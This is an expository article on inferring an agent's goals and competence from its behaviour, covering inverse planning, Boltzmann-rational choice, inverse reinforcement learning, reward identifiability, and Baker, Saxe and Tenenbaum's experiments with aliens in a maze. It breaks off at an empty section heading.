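# Inferring an Agent's Goals and Its Competence from Behaviour

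## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Cognitive scientists who model how people do this call it inverse planning. Machine-learning researchers write programs to do it and call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices in much the same way. In all three fields, the inference is difficult because an action depends on both what the agent wants and how good the agent is at getting it, and an observer can see neither.

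*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may just move erratically and reach her original destination in the end, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. The first explanation concerns how well she acts and the other two concern what she wants, but her path looks the same in all three cases. To weigh these explanations, an observer needs a theory of how goals produce movement. In most of this literature, the theory is that agents plan, more or less well, and the observer works backwards from their actions to their goals.

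### A walker in a ring

A walker stands in a corridor that forms a ring of seven squares. Two neighbouring squares, A and B, lie on the far side of the ring. A is three steps away clockwise and four anticlockwise, and for B these distances are reversed. At each moment the walker takes one step in either direction, and it receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches its goal.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a problem in which an agent makes a series of choices. An MDP has states (here, the squares the walker can occupy), actions (the two directions), and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. An MDP also has a reward function, R, which assigns each state and action a number for how much the agent wants it, negative if the agent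 wants to avoid it. In the ring, every step succeeds. In golf, another example that Baker and colleagues use, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and where the ball lands is partly luck. A goal is a special case of a reward function in which the agent wants only to reach one state, or one set of states, and the other rewards are just penalties for the steps it takes to get there.

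Behaviour can reveal only an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, someone who watches the walker set out a thousand times learns how often it goes clockwise. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into that policy, including the agent's skill, noise and bias.

Between the reward function and the policy stands the action value, Q(s,a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. In general

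Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s′) is the value of being in each of them, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the ring γ is 1 and the sums are easy. If the walker wants A and takes the shortest way after its first step, Q is −3 for a clockwise step and −4 for an anticlockwise one. If it wants B, the two numbers change places.

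A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest Q. An observer who assumed perfection would have to rule out any goal towards which the agent had ever wasted a step, and would soon run out of goals. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s,a)).

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the results into probabilities. The number β is the rationality coefficient, and an agent that follows the rule is Boltzmann-rational. (Economists usually write the rule with a noise scale, which is 1/β.) With two actions, only β and the gap between the two Q-values matter:

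| β | Chance of the better action, gap of 1 | Chance of the better action, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | practically 100% |

At β = 0 the walker chooses its direction at random. At β = 2 it usually goes the right way, but errs about one time in eight when the error adds a single step. At β = 10 it hardly errs at all. Using an intermediate β means assuming that agents make minor mistakes often and serious ones seldom.

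### From a step to a goal

Bayes' rule turns this around. For each candidate goal g,

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g).

P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the agent act. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the action at each step under the Boltzmann rule.

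Suppose the observer thinks A and B equally likely, takes β to be 2, and sees the walker step clockwise. That step is worth 1 unit more than the alternative if the goal is A and 1 unit less if the goal is B, so its probability is 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. The priors are equal and cancel, which leaves

P(A) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

A second clockwise step adds almost no evidence about the goal. From the new square, clockwise is the shorter way to both goals, so the step is likely under either one and P(A) rises only to 0.89. An action helps identify the goal when it is more likely under some candidate goals than others.

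If the walker turns back instead, its path resembles the woman's. P(A) drops to 0.53, and neither goal explains the path well, since the chance of one step out and one step back is about 1.6% under A and 1.4% under B. Baker and colleagues point out that if the observer assumes a single fixed goal, only a low β can explain a path that strays from the shortest one. An observer whose prior also includes goals that change, or goals with an errand on the way, can explain the turn by what the agent wants. Their experiments compare such priors with people's judgements.

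### Where the method came from

These inferences depend on the assumption that agents do roughly what it would be rational for them to do, which is older than the formulas. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made it the core of his intentional stance. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines this as the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system, whatever it is made of, and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. Inverse planning uses the same assumption in reverse, to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour.

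In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose that one-year-olds can interpret behaviour without attributing mental states. Infants who take this "teleological stance" relate an action, its end state and the obstacles in the situation by expecting the agent to act rationally. Their earlier paper, *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), illustrates the difference between teleological and mentalistic explanations by asking why the chicken crossed the road. The teleological answer is "to get to the other side", and the mentalistic answer is "because it wanted to be there".

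Their best-known experiment showed infants a circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. A second group saw the same jump with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then watched the circle approach the object across open ground, sometimes jumping as before and sometimes moving in a straight line. Infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, while the others looked equally long at both. In a later study, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, most infants used their foreheads too if her hands had been free, but only a few did if a blanket had kept her hands busy, and the rest used their hands. The infants seem to have assumed that she was efficient, and so inferred that using her head was part of her goal when her hands were free. More generally, an observer who assumes that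 an agent is competent has to explain every apparent inefficiency as part of the agent's goal.

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe described both studies but objected to Gergely and Csibra's almost logical account of the inference, because too many goals fit any piece of behaviour for an observer to deduce the right one. They replaced deduction with the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule, and called this "inverse planning", by analogy with the old description of vision as inverse graphics. Their model reproduced the obstacle result. When there was no obstacle, it inferred that the circle probably had a more complicated goal, which was to reach the object by way of a particular point.

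Machine-learning research on this question began separately. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first methods for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Even though they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, they faced a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among these functions, they used the heuristic of preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

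In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability for every reward function instead of choosing one, and allowed for an expert that makes mistakes. Their likelihood has the Boltzmann form, and they described its coefficient as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The prior can include knowledge about the kind of task. If the expert is probably heading for a goal, for instance, the prior can favour reward functions that are high in a few states and low in the rest. Ng and Russell's method is a special case that gives the single most probable reward function under one particular prior, when the expert is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy.

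*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward of the path), at least when the outcome of every action is certain. The model has no separate β, because doubling all the rewards makes the choice favour high-reward paths more strongly, just as doubling β would. The paper derives the formula from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution over paths that matches the average features of the observed paths (such as miles of motorway or number of left turns) and adds no other assumptions.

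The change matters when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. Ziebart and colleagues' model assigns each route a probability of one third. If the Boltzmann rule instead compares actions by the best route that follows each, the two actions at the first fork tie, so the lone route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. The same rule gives each route one third if it uses a "soft" Q-value, which rises with the number of good continuations as well as with the value of the best one. Two papers can therefore state the same rule but predict different behaviour because they compute Q differently.

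Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given the start and end of a trip, the model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for a prediction of the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action rule is small but statistically significant.

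### Several kinds of competence

β measures competence only in the narrow sense of how little noise there is in the agent's choices, and even that reading is optional. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning work, shows that the same probabilities follow from an agent that never errs. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the option it likes best, but its preferences have a momentary component that the observer cannot see. If those hidden shocks follow a suitable distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational, and what looks like an error reflects a preference the observer missed.

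β does not capture how far ahead an agent plans. A walker that looks only two steps ahead cannot see A or B from its starting square, so both directions look equally good and it sets off clockwise half the time, however large its β. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on an agent that maximised reward over only a limited number of steps, and recovered its rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. However, their likelihood did not account for limited planning, and the agent's horizon was only slightly too short.

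An agent that chooses consistently and plans far ahead can still have false beliefs. A walker that wants to reach square A but thinks A and B are swapped will take the shortest route, anticlockwise, to B. The 2009 model of Baker and colleagues excludes such cases because it assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and has true beliefs about it.

The inference also depends on the penalty for acting. Suppose the walker can stay at home, and reaching A is worth 5 to it. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the three-step trip to A is worth making. If the penalty is 2, the trip's total penalty is 6, and a walker with the same desire, beliefs and foresight stays at home. An observer who thinks the penalty is only 1 will wrongly conclude that the walker does not care about A.

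Models that estimate competence differ in which of these they estimate, and an agent can be strong in one and weak in another. In the ring example, all of them were fixed in advance. The walker planned all the way to its goal, knew where A and B were, and had a penalty of 1 per step and a β of 2. Someone observing a person in the street isn't given these values, and changing β alone changes the inference. With β = 0.5, the same clockwise step gives P(A) = 0.62, and with β = 0 it leaves the odds even.

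## Why can a different goal and a less competent agent explain the same behaviour?

Even an observer who knows exactly how competent an agent is can't recover its whole reward function from its behaviour, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. If the observer doesn't know the agent's competence, a change in the reward function can also offset a change in the planner (how the agent turns rewards into actions), leaving the behaviour the same.

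### What stays hidden when competence is known

The simplest change to an agent's rewards that doesn't affect its behaviour is adding a constant to all of them. Someone who values soup at 3 and salad at 2 chooses exactly as she would if the values were 103 and 102, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on the difference between the values. In an endless series of choices with γ below 1, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every action, so the differences stay the same. The walker in the ring is an exception because its walk ends at the goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step would turn the penalty of 1 into a gain of 1, so the walker would do best by never reaching the goal.

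Reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a more general change of the same kind. It gives every state a number Φ(s), called a potential, and replaces the reward function with

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states. If a task ends at a goal, the goal's potential has to be zero.

Suppose the walker in the ring wants to reach A, three steps clockwise, and call the first square counterclockwise C. Let Φ be −2 at C and zero everywhere else. The walker now gains an extra 2 whenever it steps onto C and loses 2 whenever it steps off. It now likes arriving at C and dislikes leaving, but the two cancel on every route to A. Walking in circles doesn't help it either. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, single steps around a loop may earn extra reward, but shaping adds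 the same total to every policy from a given starting state.

The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose that shaping raises the value of each state by its potential, so that V′(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Then

Q′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel, so the value of every action in state s rises by the same amount, Φ(s). The value of the state therefore also rises by Φ(s), as we assumed. In the Boltzmann rule, each action's weight is multiplied by the same factor, exp(β × Φ(s)), which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights over all actions.

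Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives this proof for soft Q-values and also states the converse, which economists established in 2002. If the noise is known and two reward functions lead to the same policy, they differ only by shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the same for the ordinary Boltzmann rule. They also show that if rewards can also depend on where an action leads, behaviour determines only their average over the possible outcomes.

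Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state beforehand and estimating the other rewards relative to it.

We can learn less from a perfect agent than from a noisy one, because a perfect agent's policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. If a Boltzmann-rational walker with a known β of 2 goes the wrong way 12% of the time, we can infer from its mistakes that the right way is better by about 1. We need to know β to calculate this.

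### Scale and sign

Suppose we multiply every reward by a positive number k. For a planner that goes on to choose the best action, the action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[max Q(s′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Multiplying both sides by k gives

kQ(s,a) = kR(s,a) + γE[max kQ(s′,a′)],

since the largest of several numbers is still the largest after we multiply them all by k. So if the rewards are k times as large, the action values are too. Now divide β by k. The exponent in the Boltzmann rule becomes (β/k) × kQ, which is βQ again, and every choice has the same probability as before. Behaviour depends only on the product βR. The same holds for soft Q-values, provided that the β inside their formula changes as well.

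*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that rescaling the rewards doesn't change a perfect agent's behaviour. A noisy agent's behaviour stays the same only if its competence, β, changes to compensate. For example, if someone takes the better of two options 73% of the time, the value gap could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. She may care a little and choose fairly carefully, or care ten times as much and choose ten times as noisily. Watching her make this choice many more times would confirm the 73% but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

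*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like an irrational player with a lot at stake. At the extreme, someone who picks each of two options half the time may be indifferent between them or unable to act on what she wants.

So a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. In the ring, the penalty of 1 per step set that scale. A walker with a β of 0.5 and a penalty of 4 per step would behave exactly like one with a β of 2 and a penalty of 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers only reward functions of one overall size, because otherwise the β values for different goals could not be compared.

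The product βR also stays the same if both factors change sign. An agent with a negative β favours the actions it values least. In a single choice, exp((−β) × (−Q)) equals exp(βQ), so someone who wants tea and usually picks it makes the same choices as someone who wants coffee but picks tea just as often. In a series of choices, the signs still cancel if the reversed agent's values account for the fact that it will keep choosing badly, because reversing R then reverses every Q.

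Anyone watching the tea drinker would reject the coffee explanation, but only by assumption, because her choices don't rule it out. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption by defining β as greater than zero, and other papers on Boltzmann-rational agents do much the same. An observer who allowed for any planner, however perverse, would have many more such explanations to rule out.

### The detour

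Changing the scale or sign of a goal leaves a simple relationship between how the agent ranks its options and how it behaves. A more common ambiguity is between goals that rank the options differently.

A straight street leads to a station six steps away. After three steps, a side street branches off, with a letterbox two steps up it. A walker goes three steps along the street, two steps up the side street, two steps back, and three steps on to the station, a detour of four steps.

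Perhaps the walker only wants to reach the station and is noisy. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so a step in the wrong direction wastes 2, one for the step itself and one for the step back. On this explanation, the two steps up the side street were mistakes. Or perhaps the walker had a letter to post, in which case all ten steps were correct. (To describe this errand as a reward function, the state has to include whether the walker still has the letter.) If the walker can turn back at any square and both streets continue beyond the squares it visits, the Boltzmann rule gives the whole path these probabilities:

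| β | Walker wants only the station | Walker wants to post a letter first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37% | 2.7% |
| 0.77 | 0.48% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 80% |
| 10 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

If the walker wants only to reach the station, the path is most probable when β is about 0.77. If it has a letter, the path becomes more probable as β grows. The path could therefore come from a fairly noisy walker without a letter or an exact walker with one. The exact walker always takes this path, while the noisy one takes it about once in 210 walks, so the evidence favours the exact walker with a letter. But if the observer thought beforehand that noisy walkers without letters were 210 times as common as exact walkers with them, the two explanations would be about equally probable.

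An observer who fixes β in advance has in effect already chosen between the two explanations. At any β, the path is exp(4β) times as likely with the errand as without it, because without the errand the detour wastes four steps. Suppose one walker in a hundred has a letter to post. Seeing the detour then raises the probability of an errand from 1% to 97% if β = 2, but only to 7% if β = 0.5.

Unlike a difference of scale, this difference can show up in further observations. A noisy walker would stray in other places on other days, and a walker with a daily letter would keep going to the letterbox. But further observations help only if the observer's list of possible goals is limited. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the Boltzmann rule under some reward function. One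 can find such a function by taking the logarithm of each action's probability, dividing it by any chosen β, treating the result as Q, and working back to the rewards. An observer who allows every reward function can therefore explain a drunk's tendency to veer left as a preference for going left.

This is why richer goals tend to make agents look more competent. Once the scale is fixed, β measures how closely an agent's behaviour matches the best it could have done for a particular goal. If we add the letterbox to the list of possible goals, two steps that looked like mistakes become sensible, and the best-fitting β rises. An estimate of someone's competence therefore depends partly on how many of their wants the observer has thought of.

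Bobu and colleagues show this with a robot arm that learns how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model includes three things that a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When the researchers gave the robot a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, it inferred the right goal and the highest available β. A real person's demonstration of the same goal was less precise, and the robot inferred the right goal with a lower β. The researchers then gave it another perfect demonstration, this time of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which its model didn't include. The robot assigned almost equal probability to the goals in its model and put β at the bottom of its range. If β were read as a measure of competence, this result would mean that a flawless demonstrator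 was acting almost at random.

Bobu and colleagues instead treat β as the robot's confidence that its own list of goals can explain the person's behaviour, so a low value suggests that something is missing from the list. But their calculation can't distinguish a missing goal from a clumsy person, and they acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible. With a longer list, a wrong goal may fit the person's behaviour fairly well, and the robot will attribute the remaining mismatch to slight noise.

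A person may also take a detour because of something the observer doesn't know about. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a person moves sensibly towards a goal on the robot's list, but steps around an obstacle missing from the robot's map. A robot with a fixed model of the person comes dangerously close. The paper's method lowers β as the person's movements stop fitting the model, which makes the robot's predictions less certain and its path more cautious. The robot can then avoid a collision without identifying why the person turned.

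### When it matters which explanation is right

Someone who only wants to copy an agent in the same surroundings can also ignore the difference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this point about imitation learning, in which a machine learns to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. The inferred goals can be wrong as long as they help the machine imitate, unless the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants.

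One reason to identify an agent's real goal and competence is to predict what it will do when its environment changes. The scale ambiguity doesn't affect these predictions as long as the agent's β stays the same, because behaviour in every environment depends on the product βR. A gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 10 with β = 0.1 therefore give the same predictions. Shaping is more likely to make predictions wrong, because the average E[Φ(s′)] depends on where actions lead, and that can change with the environment.

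Suppose the observer in the ring example has settled on the shaped reward function, in which stepping anticlockwise from the start earns an extra 2 because it leads to C. Someone then installs a moving walkway that carries the walker past C to the next square. A is three steps away in both directions, so a walker that only wants A sets off each way half the time. The observer still counts the extra 2 for the first step, but the walker no longer lands on C and so never loses the 2 for leaving it. With β = 2, the observer therefore predicts that the walker will go anticlockwise 98% of the time.

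Skalse and Abate (2022) show that this problem arises under each of the standard models of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule. An inferred reward function may lead to the wrong policy once the effects of actions or the discount factor change. However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant.

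In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environments in which to ask for demonstrations. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward. But their main results assume a known β, and new environments alone can't determine the scale of the reward, because behaviour depends on the product βR in all of them.

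The two explanations of the detour also predict different behaviour if the letterbox moves from two steps up the side street to five. The exact walker with a letter will still walk to it. The letterbox's position doesn't affect the noisy walker's route. With a β of 0.77, when the noisy walker first reaches the corner, it has about a 1 in 38 chance of turning up the side street and walking straight on for two steps, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of doing so for five.

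Scale matters when someone has to weigh one person's wants against another's. Suppose Ann takes a window seat 95% of the time when she can, Ben does so 73% of the time, and there is one window seat left. If both have a β of 1, the seat is worth about 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and Ann should have it. But if Ben chooses his seats in a hurry and has a β of 0.2, the seat is worth about 5 to him. Assuming that everyone is equally competent therefore understates the wants of people who choose noisily.

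A mistake about scale matters less when comparing one person's wants with each other, because it enlarges or shrinks them all by the same factor. Virk and colleagues tested this in simulated games by giving their method the wrong overall size for the rewards, from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The estimated temperature (1/β) was wrong in proportion, but the method still estimated the relative importance of the different rewards accurately.

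Helping an agent requires deciding whether its apparent mistakes are real. Suppose a navigation app can direct the walker straight to the station. If the detour was noise, this saves four steps. If the walker had a letter to post, it goes unposted. An exact walker would take four extra steps only if posting the letter was worth at least 4. If it was worth 20, removing the detour gains 4 when there was no errand and loses 16 when there was, so the app should remove it only if the probability of an errand is below 20%. Suppose two apps observe the same walk and start with the same estimate of how many people carry letters, but assume different values of β. The app that assumes a β of 2 puts the probability of an errand at 97% and keeps the detour. The app that assumes a β of 0.5 puts it at 7% and removes the detour.

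Bobu and colleagues suggest two things a robot could do when no goal on its list explains what a person is doing. If the robot and the person are working on a task together, the robot can stop and ask. If the robot is carrying out a task and the person pushes its arm off course, it may be appropriate to ignore the push and carry on. This is right if the push was an accident. But in their own example of a household robot, the person pushes the arm because she wants the cups closer to the table. The robot has no notion of distance to the table, so it would ignore her however clearly she showed it what she wanted.

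## What did Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum show, and what did they leave out?

In a series of papers from 2005 to 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals the way inverse planning describes. They showed people short animations of a figure moving through a maze, asked what it was trying to reach or where it would go next, and compared the answers with the predictions of several models, which differ mainly in the kinds of goal they allow. The value of each model's β that best matched people's answers depended on which goals the model allowed.

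In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues told 16 people that a mouse had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese from wherever it started. People then watched four runs in each of two conditions. In one condition, all the runs were direct. In the other, the mouse ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before going to the cheese. After each run, people rated whether the mouse would take a direct path or one through the spot from a new starting place. The first run was identical in both conditions, and after seeing it people expected the direct path. In the condition with the detours, they grew more confident with every run that the mouse would go through the spot again.

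The direct runs also passed through the same spot, so reaching the cheese by way of that spot was a possible goal in both conditions. People inferred this goal only when the mouse took a detour.

### Aliens in a maze

The 2009 experiments replaced the mouse with "intelligent aliens" on a grid. An alien could stay where it was or step in any of eight directions, and each step carried a penalty proportional to its length. In the first two experiments, the grid was 17 squares wide and nine high, and the letters A, B and C marked the alien's possible goals. A was in the top right corner and B in the bottom right. A wall rose from the bottom edge between the alien's starting point and these two goals, and in some mazes the wall had a gap.

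Baker and colleagues compared four models of how an observer might interpret the alien's path:

- M1 gives the alien one fixed goal, so any detour has to be noise.
- M2 lets the goal change after any step, with probability γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)
- M3 lets the alien have a subgoal, a square it wants to pass through on the way to its final goal. The prior probability of a subgoal is κ.
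- H is a simple heuristic that considers only the alien's latest movement. It is M2 with γ set to 1, so that the past has no bearing on the present goal.

If γ or κ is zero, M2 or M3 becomes M1.

In Experiment 1, 16 people watched 99 clips that stopped before the alien reached a goal. They chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. In Experiment 2, another 16 people saw 95 clips with longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In Experiment 3, 23 people predicted which of two paths an alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Each model was tested on clips that were not used to choose its settings, so overfitting would not raise a flexible model's score. The best-fitting β is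 in brackets where the paper plots it.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 (β = 0.5) | 0.57 (β = 0.5) | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 (β = 2.0) | 0.95 (β = 0.5) | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 (β = 2.5) | 0.58 (β = 1.0) | 0.96 (β = 5.0) |
| H, latest movement | 0.96 (β = 2.5) | 0.91 (β = 2.5) | 0.54 |

M2 predicted people's ratings best in Experiment 1, but H came close enough to leave some doubt about whether people were planning backwards. On most clips, all four models made similar predictions. M2 and H differed mainly in mazes with a gap in the wall, at two moments just after the alien had passed the wall. At those moments, its latest step often suited A and B equally well. If the alien had gone around the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien that wanted B could have taken the shortcut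 through the gap. H doesn't take the route into account, so it rated A and B about equally.

If the alien then stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B. M2 and H also predicted this switch, M3 predicted it only weakly, and M1 still rated A more likely because of the earlier route. People seem to remember the whole path but allow for the alien changing its mind. There is evidence that they use the whole path, but it is narrow because H failed only on these trials. The evidence against M1 is much stronger.

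Experiment 2 made M1's difficulty worse. M1 and M3 assume a single final goal throughout, so they produce the same answer for every marked point on a path. People's answers varied along the path, as did those from M2 and H.

### What the fitted β measures

In Experiment 1, β was 0.5 for M1, 2.0 for M2 and 2.5 for M3. A step directly away from the goal, which lengthens the route by 2, is about a third as likely as a step towards it when β = 0.5, but only about 1/55 as likely when β = 2 and 1/150 as likely when β = 2.5. Under the three models, the aliens therefore differ greatly in how reliably they move towards their goals, even though all three models describe the same people's judgments of the same clips.

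M1 needs a low β because it can only explain a detour as noise. Suppose an alien goes around the wall, which would waste about 4 if it wanted B, and then turns towards B. With β = 2, the route around the wall makes B roughly exp(8), or 3,000, times less likely than A. With β = 0.5, the factor is only exp(2), or about 7. M1 is slow to switch to B in either case, but at the lower β it gives the wrong answer a lower probability, which is closer to people's ratings. M2 can explain the turn as a change of goal, so it doesn't need to assume such noisy behaviour.

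So the low β in M1 compensates for goals that the model leaves out, as in the robot-arm experiment by Bobu and colleagues. The low β doesn't show that people thought the aliens were clumsy.

People's answers also don't determine β very precisely. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, reported two experiments of the same design and listed the correlations for a range of settings. As β rose from 0.25 to 4, the correlation in the first experiment stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 for the model with one fixed goal, and between 0.92 and 0.98 for the model with changing goals and γ at 0.25. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of how competent people took the aliens to be.

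In the 2009 version of Experiment 2, the best β for M2 fell from 2.0 to 0.5, and the best γ rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues offered two explanations for the lower β. This time, they had told people that the scientists who filmed the aliens were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have led people to expect noisier behaviour. Judging a past goal may also be harder than judging a present one, and people who are less sure of their answers give more even ratings. In the model, both make each movement count for less as evidence. The experiment changed the instructions and the task together, so it can't distinguish an observer who thinks the agent is unreliable from one who is unsure of their own judgement.

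The paper's text attributes a fall in β across all the models to noisier aliens, but the plotted values fell only for M2 and M3, staying at 0.5 for M1 and 2.5 for H. Even for M2, the drop may mean little, because in the 2007 results, with γ at 0.5, keeping β at 2 instead of 0.5 in the second experiment would have lowered the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.92.

### When a detour becomes a subgoal

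An observer who can add subgoals freely could invent one for every small deviation in a path. Baker and colleagues designed Experiment 3 to test when people think a subgoal is worth adding.

Each alien in this experiment had a visible final goal. People saw up to four of its paths and, after each one, predicted whether the alien would go from a new starting place straight to the goal or through a possible subgoal. The experiment varied whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall in the way, and how far the possible subgoal was from the direct route. People inferred a subgoal when an alien repeatedly detoured through the same square, and more strongly when the detours were long. They did not infer one when a wall explained the bend in the path, or when the paths were direct and shared no intermediate square.

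M3 reproduced this pattern closely. M1 always predicted the direct route, so its correlation was about zero. M2 and H could predict a new path only with an extension, and they then treated each past detour as an arbitrary change of mind, which gives no reason to expect the same detour again.

M3 needs no special rule against inventing subgoals because Bayes' rule already penalises them, an effect that statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor. A model that allows many possible goals has to divide its prior probability among them, so each one starts with a small share. A complicated goal is then favoured over a simpler one only if it explains the behaviour much better.

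For example, the grid in Experiment 3 was 17 squares by eight, or 136 squares if we ignore walls. Suppose an observer gives equal prior probability to the alien having a subgoal and having none. If there is a subgoal, it is equally likely to be at any of the 136 squares, so a subgoal at one particular square starts with odds of 1 to 136 against no subgoal. The alien then makes a detour through that square which wastes 2. By the same calculation as for the letterbox, the path is exp(2β) times as likely with the subgoal as without it. At β = 2 that is a factor of 55, which raises the odds to 55 to 136. If we compare only these two explanations, the subgoal has a probability of 29%. A second detour of the same length through the same square multiplies the odds by 55 again, which raises the probability to 96%.

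If the second detour goes through a different square, the evidence doesn't add up in this way, because a subgoal at either square explains only the path through that square. A longer detour is stronger evidence because it increases the exponent. One detour through the square that wastes 4 is as much evidence as two that waste 2 each.

The razor's strength also depends on β. With β = 0.5, a detour that wastes 2 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and it takes eight such detours to reach a probability of 96%. An observer who expects sloppy walking needs four times as many detours before seeing a purpose in them. In Experiment 3, M3 matched people's judgments best with β = 5, though any β of 2 or more gave a very high correlation. Baker and colleagues attribute the value of 5 to the less noisy paths in this experiment.

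The same principle can help to choose between whole models. M2 matched people best in Experiments 1 and 2, and M3 matched them best in Experiment 3. Baker and colleagues suggest that people's idea of a goal changed between experiments because they picked the kind of goal that best explained all the movements they had seen. To check this, they calculated each model's marginal likelihood, the probability it gives to all the paths in an experiment. The table shows the logarithms of these probabilities, so the number closest to zero in each row is the best.

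| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 | −778.5 |
| 2 | −1118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 | −1068.1 |
| 3 | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 | −391.5 |

In each experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' movements also best matched people's judgments. Even the smallest winning margin, 9.7 between M2 and M3 in Experiment 1, is a factor of about 16,000 if the logarithms are natural.

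The two rankings differ below first place, however. In Experiment 1, H explained the movements worse than any other model but matched people almost as well as M2 did. In Experiment 2, M3 explained the movements far better than H but matched people far worse. The table supports the idea that people choose a suitable kind of goal, but with only three experiments and four models, the pattern is more suggestive than conclusive.

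### What the models were given

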